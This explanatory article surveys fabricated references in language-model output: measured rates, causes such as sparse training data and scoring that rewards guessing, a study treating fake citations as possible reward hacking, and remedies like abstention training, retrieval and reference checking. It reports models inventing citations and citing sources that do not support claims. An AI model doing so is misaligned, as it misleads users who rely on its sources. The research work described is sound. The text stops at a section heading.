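# Citation grounding and automated reference checking as remedies for fabricated references in AI output

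## Fabricated references and the four methods used against them

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce them when users ask for sources, usually in correct bibliographic format, and some appear in print. Developers, publishers and researchers have four main ways to address this. They can train a model to decline when its confidence is low, have it search for documents and cite what it finds, restrict it to quoting text that occurs in a source, or check the finished references against bibliographic databases.

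A scholarly reference lists a work's authors, title, venue (the journal, conference or publisher) and year, often with volume and page numbers. Many references also include an identifier, most commonly a DOI (digital object identifier), which is a registered code that leads to the work's own web page.

### Three questions about a reference

Does the work exist? Is its record right? Does it support the claim that cites it? A reference can fail on any of these.

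Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, found a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, that cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson. They searched the major databases and found no such article, so this is a fabricated reference. They also found a 2021 conference paper that cites Kenny and Keane's "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". Kenny and Keane did publish on that subject at that venue, but under a much longer and rather different title. This is a record error, in which the work is real but the reference gives a wrong author, title, year, venue or identifier. The 2021 paper predates ChatGPT, and people were making such errors long before they used chatbots.

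An unsupported citation is harder to spot than a fabricated one, because the source is real and the reference identifies it correctly. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two models drafted updates to a lymphoma guideline and frequently described modest treatment effects as "practice-changing". A reader who looked up such a trial would find a real study with a weaker result than the draft described. One of the models also included 12 fabricated studies in its drafts. A database lookup could catch those studies but not the overstatements.

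The distinction between a fabricated reference and a record error is not always clear in practice. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, shows a reference with a real title and the right conference, but with four authors who did not write the paper and a first page on which no paper in that volume begins. Strictly, this is a record error because the work exists, but the audit classes it as hallucinated, and it does look more like a machine's reconstruction than a typing mistake. Studies draw the line in different places, so small differences between the rates they report mean little.

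A working DOI does not prove that the cited work exists either. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, checked the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had attached to fabricated references. Twelve did not resolve, and the other 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

### Why models invent references

A language model writes by predicting the next piece of text from what came before, and it learns those predictions from a very large body of documents. In memory-only generation, it relies on this training alone, without a search engine or database. The form of a reference is easy to learn this way because many bibliographies follow the same few patterns: surnames and initials, a year, a title in the vocabulary of the field, and a journal that prints such titles. But a particular paper's co-authors and page numbers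 may occur in the training text only a handful of times or never, and the model can't infer them from the pattern.

A fabricated reference can combine parts of real ones. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique and received a reference to a nonexistent 2010 article, with four authors, a volume and page numbers. The journal, the opening of the title and some of the surnames come from real publications that are unrelated to one another.

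Niimi then requested 100 references, five in each of twenty computer science topics, and compared them with the real records. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but got details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Among the references to real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75). Niimi uses citation count as a proxy for how often a paper's details appear in the training text. The slope changes at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word. These thresholds are rough because they come from 100 references by one model, but Linardon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4o write literature reviews on psychiatric disorders. It fabricated 4 of 68 references on major depression, 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder,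 about which researchers have published far less.

A model can also remember some parts of a reference and not others. Niimi found that models recall titles and first authors earliest and publication years hardly at all. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that among references that named a real paper with a working identifier, the year was right in 95.8% but the author list in only 51.7%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had made up the rest. The two studies may disagree about years because of this selection, since a model that can reproduce a paper's identifier has memorized that paper well.

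Sparse facts explain why a model lacks an answer, but not why it gives one anyway. One statistical theory blames scoring rules that give no credit for "I don't know", which make guessing always the better strategy. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for signs of this in open-weight models of 8 to 72 billion parameters. It compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that had gone through post-training, which tunes a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Across 900 questions in law, science and medicine, asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models, and the two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. Fabrication rose in a fourth base model that Naboulsi added later. Naboulsi does not claim to have proved that reward is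 the cause, and a model that had only learned to follow instructions would produce much the same results.

### How often it happens

GhostCite, the generation benchmark by Xu and colleagues, covers 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked each model for references in 40 fields of computer science, in batches of 10, 20 or 30, and obtained 331,809 that they could parse. Their program searched for every title in bibliographic databases and then on the open web, and marked a reference invalid if the closest title it found was no more than 90% similar. It marked half of all the references invalid. The rate was 14.23% for the best model, from DeepSeek, 50.92% for GPT-5, and 94.93% for the worst, Tencent's Hunyuan. When the researchers checked 400 of the invalid references by hand, they agreed with the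 program on 392.

Of the references dated 2000, 27.61% were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. This fits the sparse-facts explanation, since a new paper has had little time to be cited and discussed, and one published after a model's training data ends cannot be in that data.

Two features of GhostCite's design make the result harder to interpret. Some runs had online search switched on, so the study did not test memory alone. Search made no consistent difference to the rates, which suggests that giving a model a search function does not ensure that it uses the results. The prompt also contained example papers, and all of Grok 4's citations in the field of artificial intelligence were invalid, largely because it combined those examples.

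Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten small and mid-sized models on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology, repeating each request three times. Of 69,557 references, the share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates probably overstate fabrication. Naser compared each reference's title, authors and year with three databases and required a score of at least 80 out of 100 for a match. More than half of the failures scored between 65 and 79, and a web-search check of a sample of 75 of these found that 71 were real. If all references in that band are counted as real, the rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%.

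All ten models did worse when asked for recent work than for seminal work. GhostCite found a difference in the same direction. The size of the effect is unclear, because Naser's pooled rates for the two kinds of request are far higher than the per-model rates allow, and Naser's paper does not explain the denominators.

When a request is repeated, a model tends to give memorized references again, while its invented ones change from run to run. References that a model gave in at least two of three runs had a match 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave only once.

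Naser also reports that the models produced no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for any, and concludes that asking for citations induces the fabrication. But the prompts in the paper's appendix tell the models not to cite papers or authors. The models followed that instruction, so the result doesn't show what they would have done if the prompts had not mentioned citations.

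Newer models do better, but how much better depends heavily on the task. Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models without web search to supply it. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and 55.4% of their responses were fabricated. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every field the researchers checked. The test is hard because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was itself fabricated in the published paper, so a real paper that fits the gap may not exist.

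In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, set models an easier task. With retrieval off, each model had to cite ten recent papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care. GPT-5.3 fabricated 27 of its 100 references, DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8 and Grok-4 fabricated 50. The counts rise to 69, 23 and 73 when references with errors in their bibliographic records are included.

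*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured how often models of late 2026 invent citations when working from memory alone, though it tested citations of statutes rather than scholarly papers. It put questions from Thai court cases to 33 models and checked whether the sections they cited exist. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one in 4,940 citations, and Gemini 4 Argon one in 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2%. At the other end, the small open-weight model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0%.

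The near-zero figures may not hold for journal articles, because a country's statute book is a closed list with numbered entries, and a wrong guess at a section number will often match a section that exists. The figures also measure only whether a cited section exists. The strong models almost never invented Thai law, a real improvement over the small models, but they still cited many sections other than those the court had relied on.

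### The four methods

**Abstention** means that a model declines to give a reference or an answer it is not sure of. Training for it acts earliest, before anyone asks a question, by making declining a better response than guessing. Some models already decline in this way, whatever the reason. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the prompts and had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%. Among only the responses in which it gave a reference, the rate was 21.3%, higher than the 13.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never declined. A low fabrication rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of prompts the model declined.

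The wording of the request matters too. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) asked each model 20 questions about the skin disease rosacea, and after each answer asked for the external references it had used. Search was off, so the truthful reply was that there were none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld references on 14 of the 20 questions. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied references every time, and many were fabricated.

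**Retrieval with source-linked citations** works while the model is producing its answer. A search system fetches documents and places them in the model's input, and the model writes from them, adding markers that point to a document or passage. A model is much less likely to fabricate a reference when it chooses from a list in its input than when it relies on memory. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models cited from records they had been shown, and on average no more than 1.2% of any model's citations fell outside the list.

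Record errors can survive this, because a model may still corrupt bibliographic data as it processes search results. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) makes this point against simply connecting a model to a database. A citation marker also does not prove that the claim came from the cited document. In an experiment described in *Cited but Unused* (2026), researchers replaced facts in the retrieved passages, so that an answer with the old fact had to come from the model's memory. In the four larger models tested, between 89% and 100% of claims with the old fact still cited a passage that now stated something different.

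**Constrained quoting** also acts during generation, but it controls the wording of quotations. Software lets a string appear as a quotation only if it occurs word for word in a source. This would have blocked the seven altered quotations that *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) found in output from Google's NotebookLM, a tool that answers from documents the user supplies. It would be less effective against another error in that test, a quotation credited to an article when the words came from a referee's comment. If the comment is among the sources, the quotation passes, and only a correct record of where each passage comes from can prevent the mistake. An exact quotation may also fail to support the sentence around it.

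**Reference checking** comes last, after the text is written, and works on any bibliography, whether a person or a model wrote it. A reference checker splits each reference into its fields, looks the work up in databases such as Crossref or PubMed, compares the database record with the reference, and flags what it cannot match. This checks whether the work exists and, if the tool compares more than titles, whether the reference's details are correct. A separate tool, the support checker, checks whether the source supports the claim. It is usually a language model that reads the source and compares it with the claim.

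### Measuring a checker

Suppose a bibliography has 100 references, 10 bad and 90 good, and a checker flags 8 of the bad ones and 9 of the good ones.

- Recall is the share of truly bad references that the checker flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of good references that it wrongly flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged references that are truly bad: 8 of 17, or about 47%.

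Precision depends on the share of bad references in the bibliography as well as on the checker. If only 10 of 1,000 references were bad, the checker, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would flag 8 bad ones and 99 good ones, and precision would drop to about 7%.

Xu and colleagues ran their checker over 2.2 million references in published conference papers. It flagged 2,530, of which 739 were invalid. Its precision was therefore only 29%, even though its false-alarm rate was below one in a thousand. Sixteen research assistants needed about a month to sort the flagged references.

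Recall is harder to establish from such an audit. The researchers examined 400 of the references that had passed and found no bad ones, but bad references are so rare in this material that a sample of 400 would very probably contain none even if the checker had missed half of the bad references.

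## Theory and experiments on teaching models to abstain

A model that declined to give references it was unsure of would fabricate very few. Training a model to do this has to overcome whatever makes models guess. It also requires a signal inside the model that differs between remembered and invented references.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a calibrated language model must produce falsehoods. Calibrated means that a model's probabilities match real frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if it generates each piece of information about as often as people write it. They also assume error-free training data, so any falsehood must come from the learning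 itself.

Take a million training documents, each stating one arbitrary fact, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, and suppose that 200,000 of these facts appear exactly once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next document states a fact missing from the first million at about 200,000 in a million, or 20%. A calibrated model must therefore spend about 20% of its output on facts it has never seen. But nothing in its training data shows which unseen lunches took place, and the imaginary ones vastly outnumber the real ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false. In its simplest form, the bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

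false-statement rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the corpus is large and each truth has a great many false alternatives. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, restates the result and shows that its simple form depends on the assumption that no unseen fact is far more probable than the others. Without that assumption, the bound weakens as the corpus grows and eventually becomes uninformative.

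Kalai and Vempala use fabricated references as their first example of the problem, but they conclude that the bound hardly applies to them. Authors and institutions want people to find their publications, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on a CV, a department's web page and several indexes. Few references appear only once, except perhaps those published in the last day or so, and the theory gives no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about the rest. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another cause, since a model's parameters must hold many kinds of information besides article titles. If so, letting a model consult a database would help even if it contained nothing beyond the training data.

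The measurements fit this fairly well. Niimi found that models recalled references nearly word for word only when the paper had more than roughly 1,200 citations, yet a paper with 50 citations has certainly appeared in the training data more than once. Models fabricate or garble such references because they stored them badly, which better training could in principle fix. For a paper published after the training data ends, the model has to search for the reference or decline to give one.

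### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It builds on the idea that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognizing one. A model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when its own probabilities are used to sort valid statements from errors in an equal mixture of the two. This bound covers facts that a model saw often but represents poorly, as well as facts it saw once, so it fits references better than the earlier bound.

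The result applies to base models, before post-training. Kalai and colleagues state that errors are avoidable after that stage. A program that answered only a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, though it would predict ordinary text very poorly. This leaves the question of why falsehoods survive post-training, which is supposed to remove them.

They attribute this to how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score an admission of ignorance below a mediocre answer that contains errors. Access to search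 does not change the incentive, because a guess still scores better than abstention when the search finds nothing useful.

The remedy they propose is to make wrong answers cost something, and to state the cost in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence p that answers can then expect

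p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points. This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and at 0.9 it is 9.

Suppose a model recalls a reference with confidence 0.6, and the confidence threshold t is 0.75, so a wrong reference loses 3 points. Giving the reference has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should decline. Under ordinary grading, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, the same reference has an expected score of 0.6, so the model should give it.

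Bibliographies need a stricter threshold than single answers. A reference with confidence 0.8 exceeds the 0.75 threshold and has an expected score of +0.2. But if a model gives ten such references and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are real is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and on average two are fabricated. For a 90% chance of a clean list, the model would need a confidence of about 0.99 in each reference. A threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a penalty of 99 points for each fabricated reference.

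The score also depends on what the grader counts as one answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a long response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. At t = 0.75, the ten references are worth +2 points in total if each is scored separately. If the list is scored as a single answer, it has an 11% chance of earning one point and an 89% chance of losing three, so its expected score is about −2.6. Scoring references separately teaches a model to leave out doubtful entries, while scoring the list as a whole would often teach it to refuse the entire request.

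### Asking the same question again

Teaching a model to abstain helps only if the model has a usable measure of confidence. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) looked for one in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They asked six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, for five reference titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as fabricated if a web search for the exact wording found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

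The researchers then questioned each model about the titles it had generated, without using any outside source. They asked directly whether each paper existed, repeating the question ten times and recording the share of "yes" replies. They also tested the model indirectly by asking who wrote the paper in three separate sessions, then having the same model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. The indirect method comes from police interviews, where witnesses who were really there should agree on unprompted details. The model should recall the same authors each time for a real paper, but for an invented one it has to make them up each time.

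With GPT-4, a randomly chosen real title would outscore a randomly chosen fabricated one about 88% of the time on the author question and 89% on the best direct question, compared with 50% by chance. The author question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, and combining both kinds worked best for every model. The method performed worst on the smallest Llama 2. The larger models therefore contained information about which of their references were real, but still generated fabricated ones.

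The author check can miss a fabricated reference. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors in all three sessions, because the title was so close to that of their famous book, *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also flag a real paper when a model can name the paper but not its authors. This still happens. Topaz and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at naming real, verifiable papers but got the authors right less than half as often, so an author check would probably raise more false alarms on Sonnet 4.5.

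Another option is to keep only the references that more than one model gives. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave had a database match, compared with 87.4% of titles from two models and 95.6% of titles from three or more. Like keeping only the references that a single model repeats, this favors well-known work and discards some real papers.

Naser also trained a classifier to spot bad references from their text alone, using features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal name. Unmatched references had shorter author lists than matched ones and used "et al." less often (5% of the time, against 22%). The classifier ranked a matched reference above an unmatched one an average of 83% of the time for models it had not seen in training, but only 67% of the time for Kimi K2.5. These scores are hard to interpret because many of the unmatched references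 were probably real.

All of these checks require extra queries or miss many fabrications, and Agrawal and colleagues say that a publication index would detect fabricated references more accurately. Their result matters more for training because, if the information is already in the model, training might teach the model to act on it.

### Telling a model to abstain

The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to ask it to. Naser's prompts told the models to cite only papers they were confident exist, but also to list at least eight. Many of the references still had no confirmed match. Because the quota conflicts with the instruction, this doesn't cleanly test whether asking works, though people who want a bibliography often set a quota too.

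GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate of unmatched references, but it also cited less than DeepSeek-V3.1. On the same prompts, GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references, of which 3,149 were confirmed and 406 were unmatched, while DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 8,471, of which 6,023 were confirmed and 2,448 were unmatched. Naser suggests that GPT-5-mini's developer may have trained it to cite only when confident. The counts cannot confirm this, but they do show the usual drawback of caution, which is that the model also gives fewer correct references.

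A clear instruction works better when the model only has to detect that information is missing. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three OpenAI models 100 questions with no accompanying material and told them to abstain when evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 questions. Without the instruction, all three answered every question. The test counted any answer as a failure, even a correct one from memory, so it measured how well the models followed the instruction rather than their ability to judge what they knew.

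### Training a model to abstain

R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a simple way to train a model to abstain. It finds questions the model can't answer, replaces their correct answers with "I don't know", and trains the model on these labels and the correct answers to the other questions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used R-Tuning as a baseline. It sampled 256 answers to each training question and labeled the question "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong.

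TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A right answer gets +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Training compares each answer's score with the others in its group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average and become more likely. If it also contains right answers, those score highest and abstention tends to become less likely. With a binary reward of +1 for right and −1 for everything else, an abstention and a wrong answer get the same score, so training doesn't favor abstaining over answering wrongly.

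The researchers trained two small open-weight models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four. The table gives average results without retrieval, the condition closest to recalling a reference from memory. The last two columns are calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
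| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
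| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

R-Tuning cut Llama's wrong answers by over a third, but also cut its right answers by about the same proportion. The remaining answers were no more reliable than before, so the model had learned to decline more often without learning which questions to decline. On school mathematics, which its R-Tuning questions did not cover, the R-Tuned model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, compared with 83.0% solved without R-Tuning.

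TruthRL was much more selective. It removed more than half of Llama's wrong answers while reducing right ones by only about one percentage point, and it kept its accuracy on the mathematics problems. With retrieved documents available, Llama's right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%, and its wrong ones fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. The model trained with the two-way reward is a fairer baseline for measuring how much abstaining reduces accuracy, since it was also trained with reinforcement learning. TruthRL's accuracy was 6 to 10 points below that baseline, depending on the model and on whether it had documents. Of the answers that the trained models gave from memory, 40% were still wrong.

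The lenient reward may be part of the reason. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, so a model that followed it perfectly would give any reference it thought even slightly more likely to be real than not. Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining, which raises the threshold to 0.75. On their main test, with retrieval, this reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8% and right ones from 56.6% to 50.5%. They judged this worse than giving no reward for abstaining, but their measure weights right and wrong answers equally. With a penalty of 3, the model trained with the half-point reward scores about +3 per 100 questions, against −2 for the other. That model is probably the better choice for references, where one fabrication can discredit a whole bibliography.

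In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with a threshold stated in each prompt and a reward that matched Kalai's rule up to a constant factor. They then tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training. On 2,000 trivia questions, the original model with the same kind of prompt answered 79.4% and got 42.9% of those answers wrong. The best of the four reinforcement-learning variants answered 27.6% and got 22.1% of those wrong. Training therefore cut wrong answers from about 34 to 6 per 100 questions, but it also cut right answers from about 45 to 21.

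The untrained model did about as well with a filter. The researchers asked it whether each of its answers was true, used 500 other questions to adjust the probabilities it gave, and released only answers whose adjusted probability was above the threshold. This gave about 5 wrong and 16 right answers per 100. Under the penalty rule, it scored slightly better than any of the reinforcement-learning variants. The differences among the four variants varied too much between training runs to show which choices helped.

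Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about two percentage points. This is a problem for the proposal to put thresholds into test instructions, which relies on models adjusting their behavior to the number. Terven and colleagues point to one possible obstacle. If every response in the group sampled for a question attempts an answer, changing the threshold shifts all their rewards by the same amount, and the comparison within the group cancels the shift. The model can therefore learn about the penalty for errors only from groups in which it sometimes abstains.

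Their clearest gain came from training a separate selector to predict whether each answer is correct, without changing the answering model. The selector released 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong, which amounts to about 26 right and 4 wrong per 100 questions. On a second dataset, though, 43.0% of the released answers were wrong, and the penalties outweighed the points, so declining every question would have scored higher. Some of those errors were valid answers that the automatic grading rejected, but partly correcting the grading by hand did not raise the score above zero.

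Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the internals of ten small models to find where abstention fails. They measured how strongly each model favored starting an answer over starting a refusal, including on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary passage. This preference differed between answerable and unanswerable questions in every model, but the models still leaned toward answering an average of 27% of the unanswerable ones (range 11% to 41%). Components in the earlier layers pushed toward an answer, and those in later layers counteracted this too weakly. A small classifier that read these components directly was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own preference at deciding whether to answer. As in the 2023 result on references, the models had relevant information and did not fully use it.

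None of these training experiments tested models on references. Wei and Terven trained on short factual questions, and Nguyen's questions tested whether an answer was available. A reference is harder to grade than a trivia answer because it has several fields, and a model may be sure of the title while guessing at the co-authors. A single reward for the whole reference would teach a model to withhold real papers when it was unsure of a page number, unless the grader scored the fields separately or let the model leave some blank. The selector did badly when it moved from one set of trivia questions to another, so the gains may not carry over to bibliographies.

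### How often current models guess

Developers publish little about how they train models to abstain, but outsiders can measure the resulting behavior. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports how often models guess on its AA-Omniscience test. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined, rather than as a share of all its answers.

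The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they guess, so a strong model evidently doesn't have to guess often. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% at maximum effort, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% at high effort and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. By the same measure, TruthRL took the small Llama model from 78% to 30% without retrieval, though the numbers would differ on easier or harder questions.

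A model with a low guess rate can still make more errors than one with a higher rate. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest makes 10 errors per 100 questions, while one that answers 20% correctly and guesses on a quarter of the rest makes 20. The guess rate also does not predict how many citations a model will invent. Claude Opus 5.5 has a guess rate of 50%, but it invented almost none of its citations to Thai statutes in the NitiBench+ test. Journal articles are a harder case, and Artificial Analysis's figures do not cover them.

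### Confident errors

Every method here assumes that a model is less confident when it is wrong, and Hintsanen built a case where this assumption fails. A program sampled three answers to a question, rephrased the question to see whether the answer changed, and checked how many of the answer's words appeared in the supplied text. It blocked the answer if the combined score was too low. On ten questions whose two sources contradicted each other, the program let through seven unsupported answers from both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because the models had picked one source and repeated its answer. Ten questions are very few, but the failure is the same as with Hillier and Lieberman, since agreement shows only that the model repeats itself.

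Training can make a model's confidence less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. A confidence threshold of 0.75 has little meaning if answers held with 75% confidence are right only half the time. Errors in the training data can also cause false confidence, but the theory assumes clean data. Once several papers have copied a fabricated reference, a later model could learn it like any other, recall the same authors every time and pass a consistency check.

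A model can be certain that a work exists and that its reference details are right, yet still overstate what the work found. For example, it could be 99% sure of the title, authors and year of a trial that the lymphoma guideline drafts overstated, and be correct about all of them. The threshold rule would reward it for citing the trial even if it repeated the overstatement. To discourage this, the grader would have to read the trial and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

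## Experiments with retrieval and source-linked citations

When a model abstains, its user gets no reference. Retrieval is meant to provide a real one by having the model search for sources before it answers. In experiments, this removes most fabricated references, but it is much less effective at preventing citations to real sources that do not support the claim.

### From a question to a citation

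Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe a system that answers scientific questions this way. They first split 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words, which gave 234 million passages. They then converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. When a question arrives, the system works through these steps:

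1. **Search.** The system turns the question into an embedding and finds the 100 closest passages. It also searches the Semantic Scholar database by keyword and sends the question to a web search engine restricted to academic sites.
2. **Ranking.** A second, slower model reads the question alongside each candidate passage and scores its relevance. The system takes citation counts into account, allows at most three passages from any one paper and keeps the best ten.
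3. **Prompting.** Software numbers the ten passages and places them in the model's input with the question.
4. **Writing.** The model writes an answer, adding the number of a passage after each statement that relies on it.
5. **Revision.** The model lists up to three criticisms of its draft, searches again if something is missing, and rewrites. It then looks for statements that still need a source and adds one.
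6. **Resolution.** Software looks up each number and shows the reader the paper it belongs to.

Simpler systems skip the revision. A deep research agent repeats the search many times, often more than a hundred, before it finishes a report.

### Closed lists and typed addresses

The resolution step determines whether a fabricated reference is possible. If the model can write only a number, and software fills in the title, authors and address from the search record, every reference belongs to a document that the system retrieved. Software can catch a number that matches no passage, such as 14 when there are only ten. Record errors also become rare because the model never retypes the bibliographic details, though it can still choose the wrong number.

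Other systems let the model type the address or the whole reference. The model can then easily copy a real address from the search results, but nothing stops it from typing one from memory that may be wrong. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) used both designs in their prompts for *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. One prompt supplies numbered sentences and allows only their numbers as citations. The other requires an answer followed by a list of sources, and its example is a Wikipedia address that the model has to write out.

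A developer can also limit citations to retrieved pages after the report is written. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared the web addresses in finished reports with a log of the pages the system had retrieved, and discarded any that were not in the log. This removes invented addresses, along with any real ones that the model generated from memory without opening the page. The permitted sources also have to be ones a reader can look up. In MS-Agent, one of the systems they studied, final reports sometimes cited the identifiers of the system's own internal notes.

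### Citation recall and citation precision

To measure whether the cited passages support an answer, researchers mostly use citation recall and citation precision, two scores that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. The names can be confusing because a reference checker's recall and precision measure something else.

**Citation recall** is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, read together, support all of it. Otherwise it scores 0.

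**Citation precision** is the share of citations that help support their statements. A citation scores 0 if its statement failed the recall test. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, meaning that the cited passage does not support the statement on its own and the statement's other citations are enough to support it.

Suppose an answer has four sentences. The first cites passage A, which supports it. The second cites B and C, which support it only in combination. The third cites D, which supports it on its own, and E, which is about something else. The fourth cites F, which doesn't support it. Three of the four sentences are supported, so citation recall is 75%. Four of the six citations (A, B, C and D) help support their sentences, so citation precision is 67%.

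Neither score measures the quality of the answer. Gao and colleagues point out that a program could copy the top search result, cite it, and score almost perfectly, so their benchmark, ALCE, also grades correctness and fluency. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counts nine later studies that reused ALCE.

ALCE uses a language model to decide whether a passage supports a statement. To test the effect of optimizing for this scoring model, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one set of questions, the automatic score rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the score from human raters rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. Nearly half of the apparent gain came from selecting answers that the scoring model overrated.

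### Citing while writing or afterwards

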